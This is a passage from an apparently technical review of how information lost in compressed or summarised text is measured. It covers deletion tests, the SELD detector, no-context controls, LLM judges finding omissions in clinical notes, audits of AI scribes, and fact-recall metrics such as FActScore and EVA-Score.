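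The effect of a deletion also depends on which sentence is removed. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) tested models on MuSiQue questions that need three facts, each from a different paragraph. They gave the models different subsets of those paragraphs and replaced the missing ones with related but unhelpful paragraphs, so that every text had three. Success stayed near zero until the text included the paragraph for the last step. On questions where each step depends on the one before, a model with the first two paragraphs but not the third succeeded 6% of the time. It did much better with the third paragraph and either of the others. A deletion test that removes an early step can therefore leave the answer intact, because the last paragraph still contains it.

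Li and colleagues also generated ten answers from each text. In a case from a medical exam, a newborn has a bowel disorder that only a biopsy can confirm. The model named the disorder in two of ten attempts from the patient's history alone, in four with an X-ray added, and in all ten with the biopsy as well. With a single attempt, the model could have answered correctly by chance, making the history seem sufficient. Lei and Liu generated one answer per text by always choosing the most probable next word. This removes random variation between attempts, but it also hides how likely the model was to give a different answer.

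Two models may answer differently from the same shortened text, as with the travel guide, because each relies on its own training once the evidence is gone. Li and colleagues therefore define sufficiency as the chance that a particular model answers correctly from a particular text. On one set of 600 MuSiQue texts containing anywhere from none to all of the evidence, the average success rate ranged from 25% for a small Qwen model to 43% for the much larger Kimi K2.6.

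Lei and Liu looked for this effect in ten pairings of models from different families. They took cases where deleting a supporting sentence had left the first model's answer unchanged, and gave the same text to the second model. In six pairings, the deletion changed the second model's answer more often than the control deletion did. Only one pairing gave clear evidence that the second model's answers got worse, so the harm to later readers is plausible but not well measured.

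### A detector that looks beyond the chosen answer

Before a language model writes a word, it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. The highest score usually decides what it writes, and the others leave no mark on the page. Lei and Liu built their detector, SELD, on the idea that losing evidence may shift those other scores even when the winner stays the same. It works in five steps:

1. Give the model the question and the full text, and record its scores for all possible first tokens of the answer.
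2. Do the same with the shortened text.
3. Subtract the average from each list, so that a constant added to every score makes no difference (centring).
4. Divide each list by its overall size, so that a uniform rise or fall in the model's confidence makes no difference either (scaling).
5. Compare the two lists by cosine similarity and subtract the result from 1.

With $o_i$ for the scores from the full text, $x_i$ for those from the shortened text, and bars for averages, the result is

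$$\text{SELD} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(o_i-\bar{o})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (o_i-\bar{o})^2}}$$

which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation of the two lists. The made-up scores below use a vocabulary of four words and the question of which side cars drive on.

| Next word | Full text | Harmless sentence deleted | Evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 9 | 5 | 10 |
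| left | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| both | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| neither | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of "right" | 0.997 | 0.930 | 0.997 |
| SELD | 0 | 0 | 0.067 |

"Right" is the most likely answer in all three cases. The harmless deletion halves all the gaps between the scores, so the model is less sure but its preferences follow the same pattern. Deleting the evidence leaves the probability of "right" unchanged but reorders the unlikely words. A check based on probabilities would flag the harmless deletion, while SELD flags the damaging one.

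In the case of Lang and Goss, Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, was thousands of times larger for the harmless deletion than for the damaging one. SELD was more than three times larger for the damaging deletion than for the harmless one.

For the main test, Lei and Liu collected 2,414 new questions and fixed their comparisons before running any model. A method passed a pair if it scored the evidence deletion higher than the control, so guessing would pass half the time. Among pairs with unchanged answers, SELD passed 82.7% and Jensen–Shannon divergence passed 70.3%. A third method, which measures how much less probable the original answer became, passed 53.9%, hardly better than chance. These two alternatives to SELD depend mainly on the few most likely words, whose probabilities barely change when the answer stays the same. SELD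 still passed about 82% when Lei and Liu left out the 1,000 likeliest tokens, so removing the evidence also changes the probabilities of words the model would almost never write.

A simpler method came closer than Jensen–Shannon divergence. A ranking model that judged only how relevant the deleted sentence was to the question, without running the answering model, passed 75.7%, which means much of the task is recognising a relevant sentence.

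SELD did about as well on text that LLMLingua-2 had cut to half its length. Lei and Liu removed either the surviving evidence words or an equal number of other words from this compressed text, and SELD identified the evidence removal in 83.2% of cases.

These pass rates apply to two edits of the same length, made to the same text. Real compressors produce outputs that differ in length and in what they keep. When Lei and Liu compared such outputs, they could not reliably identify which had kept more of the evidence using either SELD or Jensen–Shannon divergence, with success rates between 44% and 56%. SELD's advantage is also uncertain for MuSiQue questions that were still answered correctly from the unanswerable texts, where its pass rate was 67.2% against 58.1% for Jensen–Shannon divergence, on only 141 questions. When the answer itself has been lost, comparing answers works far better,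 and Lei and Liu recommend using the two checks together.

### The no-context control

SELD needs the model's scores for every token, which many commercial services do not provide. A simpler check that needs only the answers is to ask every question a third time with no text and see how many the model can still answer.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly from full documents and 68 from compressed ones. The second score is 85% of the first, but how much of the documents' contribution compression preserved depends on how many questions the model answers correctly without any documents.

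| Documents | Full | Compressed | None | Share of the benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a well-known subject | 80 | 68 | 50 | 18/30 = 60% |
| Private records | 80 | 68 | 10 | 58/70 = 83% |

For the well-known subject, the documents contributed only 30 correct answers and compression lost 12 of them. For the private records they contributed 70, and the same loss of 12 is much less serious. The last column comes from

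$$\text{share kept} = \frac{S_{\text{compressed}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

where $S$ is the score in each condition. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, uses the same ratio but takes as the upper reference the model's score when it receives only the relevant passages. Xia treats the ratio as undefined if the evidence brings no improvement. It is also unreliable when the improvement is small. If the model scored 76 with no text and 80 with all of it, a single question would move the result by 25 percentage points.

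In Pan and colleagues' LongBench results, the model scored 39.7 on questions about one document when given the full text, 29.8 when given LLMLingua-2's compressed version, and 15.6 in the control, with no document. LLMLingua-2 therefore kept 75% of the full-document score but 59% of the gain from having the document. Selective-Context kept 41% of the score and about 2% of the gain.

Some compression studies include a no-context control in their results. *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (2025) uses the model without any context as its lower baseline. *Linear-Time Context Compression with State-Space Encoding* (2026) places each result on a scale from 0 (no context) to 100 (full context).

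The score a model gets without the evidence can be high, and it differs between sets of questions. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), models without search tools answered 20–44% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, but every model scored below 2% on a new set about recent and obscure facts. *From Crawled to Published* (2025), by contrast, found that almost no BrowseComp-Plus answers were available from memory, but that most correct answers on KILT needed no retrieved text. The score without evidence also depends on the model and the prompt, so it isn't safe to reuse a figure from one study in another.

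The prompt matters because models sometimes decline to answer. *From Crawled to Published* first let its model reply that it had too little context, then asked for its best guess, since a model may know an answer that it won't state. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no text but only 18.6% when it had retrieved passages. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share fell from 84.1% to 52%. If a model refuses with no text but guesses from a shortened one, the no-text score is too low, and correct guesses are counted as information the compressor kept. Asking for a best guess in every condition avoids this. Giving the model random documents instead of no text, as Krishna and colleagues did, may also help, because the model still has something to read.

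Researchers can instead drop the questions that models answer from memory. *GACC-Bench* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) removed any question that at least one of four models got right without the text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then correctly answered 6.46% of the remaining 2,571 questions with no context and 99.38% with the full text, so almost the full range of scores is available to measure what a compressor keeps. Each compressor was given the reader's general purpose but not the questions. When compressors could keep a tenth of the tokens, the best of ten models, GPT-6-Astra, reached 57.41%, which is 55% of the gain from no context to the full text.

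On a smaller set of questions, LLMLingua-2 scored 11.52% with a twentieth of the tokens, not far above the floor. It was at a disadvantage because it had no information about the reader's purpose. Filtering also favours difficult questions about obscure details, so losses on ordinary questions may be smaller.

### From short answers to long ones

Lei and Liu tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and limited answers to 32 tokens, so we can only infer whether silent evidence loss is as common in long answers from the strongest models. Larger models know more, so more of their answers should stay the same when the evidence is removed, but they may also be better at noticing that it is missing.

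These tests are hard to apply to long answers. Lei and Liu could count an answer as unchanged if it matched the original word for word, ignoring differences such as capital letters and punctuation, but a long answer rarely comes out the same twice, even from the same text. Replacing the exact match with BERTScore would bring back the weaknesses described earlier. SELD would also need changes because it uses the scores for the first token, and a long answer may begin with "The" whatever follows. Comparing later tokens is harder because the two answers soon differ in wording, and each word a model writes affects its scores for the next.

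Long answers also depend on many facts, so a text can lose the support for one sentence and keep it for the rest. *GACC-Bench* gives some idea of how often that might happen, because its questions come in groups of about five that serve the same purpose. Given the full text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered every question in 96.8% of the groups. Given GPT-6-Astra's compressed versions, which were a tenth of the length, it did so in 14.8%. Liu and colleagues tested short answers, but a model writing a report that needed all five facts would usually have had to fill in or omit at least one.

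Krishna and colleagues did test long answers, but with a 2021 model of 486 million parameters and measures they showed to be unreliable. Their random-document control would still work with current models if researchers compared individual facts instead of overall scores. The no-context control could work the same way. A model that had never received the bridge notice could still write that buses will take a diversion, so that sentence in an answer written from compressed text is no evidence that the bus route survived compression, but the name "Mill Road" would be.

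## LLM judges asked to find missing facts, in tests and in clinical use

A developer who has the source and the summary can ask an LLM judge whether the summary left anything out. LLM judges usually match human ratings of long answers better than BERTScore does, but those ratings combine judgments of several qualities, so matching them well is only weak evidence that a judge can find a particular missing fact.

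An LLM judge can't quote an omission from the summary and compare it with the source, as it can with a false statement. To find an omission, the judge has to decide which facts in the source belong in the summary, then search the whole summary for each of them. If the prompt is only "Is anything missing?", the judge has to do both steps without guidance.

### Missing lines in poems, numbers and code

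*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this task by giving a language model a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asking it to list the missing lines. The 4,302 test cases used poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed code changes from GitHub. An ordinary file-comparison program could solve nearly all of them. The benchmark scored answers by $F_1$, so copying out the whole document would find every missing line but lower precision.

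| Model | Poems (%) | Numbers (%) | Code (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Three of the 14 models also took a version of the test that added lines from the Harry Potter books instead of deleting lines. On the poems, all three scored about 99.5%, compared with 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% with deletions. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a line of Harry Potter stands out in a poem by its style as well as by being new.

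Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate parts of a text to one another. The model compares each token with the others in its input and draws most on those that fit best, but a deleted line leaves no tokens to compare. When the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also reveal where the gaps are and how many to look for.

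The 14 models tested did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for checking nearly complete summaries. Letting a model reason before answering improved its score by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens per document. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably score higher.

Checking a summary is harder in one respect than checking the edited poems, because a summary rewords its source and leaves most of it out on purpose. Every surviving line in the poems matched the original word for word, so any original line without a match was missing.

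### Clinicians' notes as an answer key

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on notes of medical consultations. Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI output. One of the judges comes from the authors' own product, and they designed the method the paper recommends. They have released the benchmark, the prompts and most of the judgements, so others can check the results.

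Testing whether an LLM judge can find missing facts requires notes in which a known fact is missing. Two public collections pair consultations with clinicians' notes, which researchers usually treat as correct. PriMock57 has recordings of British clinicians consulting with actors playing patients, and ACI-Bench has simulated American visits. Fox and colleagues had a language model compare 98 of these notes with their transcripts, and every note differed from its transcript in a way that could affect the patient's care. The table shows the average number of such differences per note.

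| Difference from the transcript | PriMock57 (53 notes) | ACI-Bench (45 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| Error | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Unsupported statement | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Uncertainty turned into certainty | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| All | 10.7 | 7.1 |

In one case of the last kind, the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion" and the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

These errors affect any score that compares a candidate with the reference, including ROUGE-L and BERTScore. A candidate loses precision if it records an allergy missing from the reference, and it can score higher by repeating the reference's mistakes. Each PriMock57 note is missing about six important facts, and recall against that note cannot detect when a candidate omits them too.

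The 100% figure depends on a single model applying a strict standard. PriMock57's notes are also brief by design, which inflates the count of missing facts, and a clinician may have good reasons to leave something out. Even if half of the differences were acceptable, a typical note would still have several that were not.

### Grading how much a missing fact matters

Fox and colleagues wanted a severity grade for each fact, because losing a drug allergy is worse than losing a remark about the weather. They first had two generations of the same model grade 171 details without written rules. The two gave the same grade 66% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.18, which implies that chance alone would produce about 59% agreement. Of the 52 details that one model graded "supporting", the other graded 37 "critical".

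They then wrote a rubric that graders apply in order:

1. If the error could lead a clinician to do something different, it is critical.
2. If it removes a safety net, such as an allergy or a warning sign to watch for, it is also critical.
3. If it only weakens the note as a record, it is supporting.
4. Otherwise it is peripheral.

With the rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 details. Not all of the rise from 0.18 is due to the rubric, because the graders and most of the details also changed. In a comparison closer to the original, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, still a large improvement.

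The rubric also made the grades harsher. One model rated 51% of a set of details critical without it and 64% with it. An independent clinician who applied the rubric to 12 errors gave the same grade as the models on nine and was one grade away on the other three. A physician among the authors gave the same grade on 16 of 20. One clinician tended to grade more harshly than the models and the other more leniently, so these small samples don't show whether the rubric is too harsh. Similar rules might help experts agree on how much completeness matters when they compare whole reports, but the council's accountant would need a different rubric from one written for clinical safety.

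### Five hundred notes with one planted error

Because the reference notes were unreliable, Fox and colleagues made their own list of the facts in each transcript. A model wrote the list without access to any note, and three further model calls checked it. The team used the list to correct the clinician's note, then made a copy with one deliberate error. The benchmark has 500 such pairs. In 298, the copy omits a fact, and in 202 it contains an added or altered statement.

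Removing a fact completely was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. About a third of the facts in the repaired notes appeared in more than one place, and 44% of attempts at complete removal failed a check, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. The benchmark therefore includes notes that still contain part of the fact and notes that state it again elsewhere.

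A judge read the transcript and one note at a time. The main measure is how often it scored the damaged note below the intact one, with ties counting as half:

$$D = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. The measure makes the judge look better than it would in practice, because a developer checking a real summary has no intact copy to compare it with. Fox and colleagues therefore also counted how many damaged notes and how many intact notes each judge flagged.

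They tried eight judge designs on 495 of the pairs. All used the same GPT model, which answered without reasoning first. Some asked only whether the transcript supported the note, and others also asked whether anything important was missing. The judge gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and answered either once or eight times. The table includes four of the eight designs.

| Question, answer, number of calls | $D$, added or altered | $D$, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged (%) | Intact notes flagged (%) |
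|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Support only, score, 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3 | 32.1 |
| Support and completeness, score, 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3 | 6.5 |

Across all eight, $D$ ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The best design ranked 43% of the omission pairs correctly and gave both notes the same score in another 41%. When judging single notes, it flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the intact ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

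In 57 of the 293 omission pairs, the fact still appears elsewhere in the damaged note, usually under a different heading, so these omissions are not strictly information loss. The best design scored 0.53 on these pairs, barely above chance. It scored 0.69 on pairs where the fact was missing entirely, still far below its 0.94 on false statements.

Two of the designs gave a similar pattern with a Gemini model as the judge, with $D$ about 0.95 for added or altered content, and 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions. But one of these designs flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the intact ones, which no GPT design had managed. How well a judge finds omissions in single notes therefore depends on the model. The Gemini model also had to reason before answering, which may have helped.

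### Changing the prompt and changing the task

Fox and colleagues tried several ways to improve the judges. The first four rows of the table show results for all the pairs, and the other rows show results for 151 pairs they set aside.

| Change | Effect on $D$ for omissions |
|---|---|
| Also asking whether anything is missing (average) | +0.052 |
| A score instead of yes or no (average) | +0.053 |
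| Eight calls instead of one (average) | +0.036 |
| An explicit instruction to report omissions | +0.051 |
| Automatic prompt optimisation | +0.004 |
| High reasoning budget | +0.101 |
| A list of the transcript's facts in the prompt | +0.064 |
| A list of facts and a separate verdict on each | +0.216 |

The changes to wording and voting raised $D$ slightly but didn't make any judge reliable enough to use on single notes. Asking about completeness made the yes-or-no judges flag more of the damaged notes, but also more of the intact ones. Explicitly instructing a judge to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% with no extra false alarms, but that judge was already flagging 12.1% of intact notes.

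The team optimised prompts with GEPA, a program in which a model reads a judge's mistakes and rewrites its prompt. GEPA keeps a rewrite if it scores better. One rewritten prompt did well on the 20 consultations used to select it but showed no gain on 47 new ones. GEPA had tested every prompt on a judge with no reasoning budget. A prompt from an earlier run told the judge to list the transcript's facts before checking them, which the judge couldn't do without that budget. With a reasoning budget, the same prompt's score rose from 0.55 to 0.67, making it one of the two best detectors in the study. Prompt optimisation therefore failed partly because of how the team ran it.

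The other detector splits the work into separate steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without access to the note.
2. A second call removes unsupported or repeated facts and grades the rest with the severity rubric.
3. The judge decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent in the note.
4. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

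| Detector | Notes with omissions flagged | Intact notes flagged | Critical omissions flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step check | 24.6% | 2.7% | 39.7% | $0.45 |
| Optimised prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 58.9% | $0.046 |

Both are clear improvements, but the better one still misses nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. The step-by-step check identifies the missing fact, whereas the optimised prompt returns only a score, so a clinician would have to reread the note to find the problem. Neither works well when a fact missing from one part of the note still appears in another. The step-by-step check flagged none of those 57 notes, and the optimised prompt flagged four.

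The final step avoids the dilution that affects BERTScore. When the verdicts on about 38 facts are averaged, intact notes score 0.953 and notes with an omission score 0.929. At the same false-alarm rate, a threshold on this average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. Fox and colleagues devised the rule after seeing the results on those notes, so the 20.6% could be inflated, but the rule caught 27.8% of the other 162 omission pairs.

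A more serious worry is that the step-by-step check may be good mainly at finding what the benchmark counts as a fact, since both work by listing facts from a transcript and the same model makes both lists. Fox and colleagues respond that a simpler fact-by-fact method, with different prompts and a different model to list the facts, reached a $D$ of 0.80 on the reserved pairs, about the same as their own method. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the step-by-step check and the best single-prompt judge disagreed, without revealing which method had given which verdict. The physician, who is a co-author of the paper, agreed with the check on all ten.

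Checking a note against a list of facts can miss false statements, because adding one doesn't remove any of the listed facts. On added or altered content, the step-by-step check's average score had a $D$ of 0.66, well below that of every single-prompt design. Factual-consistency metrics detect false statements but ignore omissions, so a developer would need to run both kinds of check.

### Audits of AI note-takers

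Tests with planted errors can't measure how often real products lose facts. The notes in these tests resemble those from ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's note. Several teams have audited notes from real scribes.

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned 11 real appointments into scripts. Medical residents and researchers read the scripts aloud to two commercial scribes. The residents then checked the 44 draft notes and found 127 errors across 31 of them.

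Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five digital scribes. Two clinical experts had listed the key items for each visit, and on average 26.3% of those items were missing or wrong in the notes. Two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, tested a chatbot instead of a scribe. They gave ChatGPT-4 each transcript three times and counted 23.6 errors per case. Only 53% of the items were correct in all three notes, and nearly 30% were correct in one or two. So the model's notes often lost facts that it could include on another attempt. The two studies aren't independent, because Anderson and colleagues reused the visits and lists of items from this one.

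Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied an AI scribe in everyday use. Over two months, 31 physicians at a Californian health system checked 356 draft notes from their own appointments. They reported omissions in 18% of the notes, invented content in 11.5% and misplaced or misattributed content in 9.3%.

The largest audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), is by the team behind the planted-error benchmark. It covered 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. A language model checked each note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute the 5,898 that seemed important, and a third model settled disagreements. The 618 errors that survived appeared in 31.3% of the notes.

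| Audit | Who or what found the errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | Raters with a list of expected items | 86.3% |
| Biro and colleagues, product A | Residents who had read the scripts | 83% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Raters with a list of expected items | 76.3% |
| Biro and colleagues, product B | Residents who had read the scripts | 54% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Physicians, from memory | 45% |
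| Fox and colleagues | Language models | 23.1% |

(The 45% is 64 of the 142 problems that Taylor and colleagues' physicians reported.)

The shares probably differ as much because of the methods as because of the scribes. When raters check a note against a list of expected items, every absent item counts as an omission, but an invented statement isn't on the list and counts only if a rater notices it. Fox and colleagues' models had the opposite bias, upholding 24.6% of suspected inventions but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, since it is easier to argue that a missing fact wasn't important than that a false one is true. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, a quarter were rejected because the note stated the fact elsewhere.

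Two clinicians, working separately, reviewed 13 errors that the models had rated important and then rejected, and called all 13 genuine. They also accepted nearly everything else they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree. In a sample of 115 notes, Fox and colleagues told the same model to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, instead of refuting whatever it could, and the share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A scribe's error rate therefore means little unless the judge's instructions are reported with it.

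Omissions were common in every audit, but they weren't always the most dangerous errors. Physicians in Taylor and colleagues' pilot rated 7 of the 64 omissions as a serious risk, compared with 9 of the 41 inventions. In Anderson and colleagues' study, 9 of the 13 most severe errors involved omissions, but the only one the raters thought could be fatal was mainly a distortion. The doctor had ordered immediate admission and antibiotics for a patient with pneumonia and sepsis, but according to the note, admission would be considered and antibiotics started only if tests confirmed an infection.

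Ontario tested AI scribes before recommending 20 of them to its doctors in 2024. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), 17 of the 20 missed important details about patients' mental health in simulated conversations, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed.

### What each method can count

Audits show which facts real products lose. Tests with planted omissions mostly can't show this, because researchers choose which facts to remove. In *One note in three*, the largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. One scribe regularly left out the diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient. In one case, the note included advice for gastroenteritis but never mentioned the condition.

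Audits can also show where a fact was lost. Transcripts from four of the scribes in Anderson and colleagues' study averaged 13.9 errors per visit, and about a fifth of these errors reached the notes. When speech recognition drops a fact, the language model never receives it. A judge that compares the note with the scribe's own transcript won't find that loss, because the fact is missing from both.

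But an audit counts only the errors that someone noticed. Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to spot, because clinicians have to remember the conversation instead of recognising a mistake on the page. Taylor and colleagues' physicians typically checked their drafts about four hours after the appointment, so 18% may be too low. A test with planted errors avoids this problem, because the researchers know what is missing and can count what reviewers fail to catch. In one test that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and did about as well on omissions as on false statements. That suggests the large gap in detecting the two is particular to LLM judges, though the physicians' task was different.

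A test with planted omissions can also make a detector look more precise than it will be in use. Fox and colleagues ran their detectors on 261 real scribe notes from the audit, 87 with a confirmed omission and 174 in which the audit had confirmed no error. The step-by-step check flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the others, while the optimised prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. These false-alarm rates were seven or eight times those on the benchmark, where each damaged note lacked one fact and the intact notes had been repaired until almost nothing was missing. Real notes leave out many things, and some of the "false" alarms were probably real omissions that the strict audit had rejected.

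After the team reset its threshold on the real notes, the optimised prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and flagged 5.2% of the others. If a clinic's scribe wrote 1,000 notes and 180 had an omission, the rate that Taylor and colleagues' physicians reported, the prompt would flag 58 of the 180 and 43 of the other 820. A clinician who reread only the flagged notes would find an omission in more than half of them, but would sign the other 122 incomplete notes without rereading them.

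## Measures that check for each fact

In Fox and colleagues' tests, judges found more omissions when they checked a note against a list of facts, one at a time. Many newer measures work this way. A person or a program lists the facts the new text should keep, checks whether each one is there, and reports the share found. Losing one fact in ten then lowers the score by 0.1, compared with little more than 0.01 under BERTScore.

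Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, add weights to the list. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance $r$ (how directly it helps answer the question) and for salience $s$ (how central it is to the topic). Then

$$\text{importance} = \alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s-1}{4}, \qquad \text{weighted recall} = \frac{\text{importance of the facts covered}}{\text{importance of all the facts}}$$

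Suppose the council publishes a longer notice about the Harrow Lane bridge, and a resident asks how the closure will affect travel. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, each fact's importance is proportional to $r+s-2$, so this example uses $r+s-2$ as the weight.

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Weight | In summary A | In summary B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is closed | 5 | 5 | 8 | yes | yes |
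| It will reopen in October | 5 | 5 | 8 | yes | no |
| Buses will use Mill Road | 5 | 4 | 7 | yes | no |
| It closed on 3 March | 4 | 4 | 6 | no | no |
| Bus journeys will take ten minutes longer | 4 | 3 | 5 | no | no |
| Lorries must use the ring road | 4 | 3 | 5 | no | no |
| Inspectors found cracks in two supports | 2 | 3 | 3 | no | yes |
| Repairs will cost £4 million | 1 | 3 | 2 | no | yes |
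| The bridge opened in 1931 | 1 | 2 | 1 | no | yes |
| The council last painted it in 2009 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |

Summary B covers five of the ten facts and summary A only three, so plain recall is 0.5 for B and 0.3 for A. With weights, A scores 23/45, or 0.51, and B scores 14/45, or 0.31. The order reverses because most of B is about facts that are of little use to the resident.

### Accurate but nearly empty

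A measure that checks only whether a text's claims are true would give full marks to both summaries, and also to a one-sentence summary saying that the council last painted the bridge in 2009.

The best-known measure of this kind is *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which splits a text into atomic facts and reports the share that a trusted source supports. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check every fact against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which can search the web, 71.5%. Checking single facts improves on judging whole sentences, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

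FActScore divides by the number of facts the text states, so it does not count missing facts. Min and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. Its claims are accurate, but it doesn't explain how she was restored to the line of succession and became queen.

The score doesn't reflect how many facts a model provides. In their tests, two small models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored about 40%, but Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 facts and Vicuna's 46. A reader would get about 7 supported facts per biography from Alpaca and 18 from Vicuna. Facts near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the start, so a model could raise its score by stopping early. The score also leaves out refusals, and ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts next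 to the score.

### Adding recall

One early fix was to choose a number $K$ and give full recall to any text with at least $K$ supported facts. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that a suitable $K$ is hard to choose and that the score doesn't show what is missing. The score also gives $K$ trivial facts the same credit as $K$ essential ones.

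Dejl and colleagues instead compare an answer with a set of background texts on the same question, using three methods. The first splits all the texts into single statements and checks, for each background statement, whether any statement in the answer implies it. The second generates questions about the texts and compares the answers found in each text. The third and simplest prompts a language model with all the texts to identify which facts are covered and which are missing. When they checked 50 cases by hand, the output was fully correct in 48% of cases for the first method, 66% for the second and 88% for the third.

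The simplest method succeeded while LLM judges did poorly on clinical notes, perhaps because its task was easier. The 50 cases came from a collection of contradictory Wikipedia passages, where the missing fact is often the other side of the contradiction, which is probably much easier to spot than one lost fact among forty. On a second collection with longer texts, the simple method sometimes failed to recognise the same fact in different words, and its accuracy depended more on which model did the checking.

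Jafari and colleagues built their list from documents that a search program retrieved, and tested six language models on three sets of questions. Recall was 3–11% for biographies, 4–9% for general writing tasks, and 30–44% for questions on 38 factual topics. They conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall, which holds for the biographies and writing tasks, but three of the six models had higher recall than precision on the factual topics.

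The very low scores probably result as much from the lists as from the models. Only 13% of the claims in GPT-4o-mini's biographies counted as supported, although human annotators had found support for 58% of the older ChatGPT's claims about the same 183 people. The retrieved passages may have contained too little information. The model that extracted the facts was also instructed to look for "something unusual about the topic" and avoid general statements, so a biography could cover a person's whole career and still miss most of the listed facts.

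### A reference summary as the list

*EVA-Score* (2024) takes its facts from a reference summary, in four steps:

1. ChatGPT splits the reference and the candidate into atomic facts.
2. A smaller model, Mistral-7B, links the candidate's facts into chains, so that "the bridge closed on 3 March" adds only the date to "the bridge closed". If the first fact is wrong, the error doesn't count again in the second.
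3. GPT-4 adds relations that span several sentences, and a program removes any that repeat facts already on the list.
4. For each candidate fact, BERTScore finds the closest reference fact, and Mistral-7B decides whether they match.

The final score combines precision and recall into $F_1$.

Annotators listed and matched the facts in 50 summaries by hand, then calculated an $F_1$ over these atomic facts. For single texts, EVA-Score's Pearson correlation with their scores was 0.71, compared with 0.53 for BERTScore, 0.31 for ROUGE-1 and 0.31 for GPT-4 asked directly for a score. The comparison favours EVA-Score because it follows the same procedure as the annotators.

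The system-level rank correlation is 1. The other metrics' Kendall coefficients at that level are mostly multiples of a third, as they would be if only four items were ranked. A random ordering of four items has a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly, so the correlation of 1 is weaker evidence than it looks.

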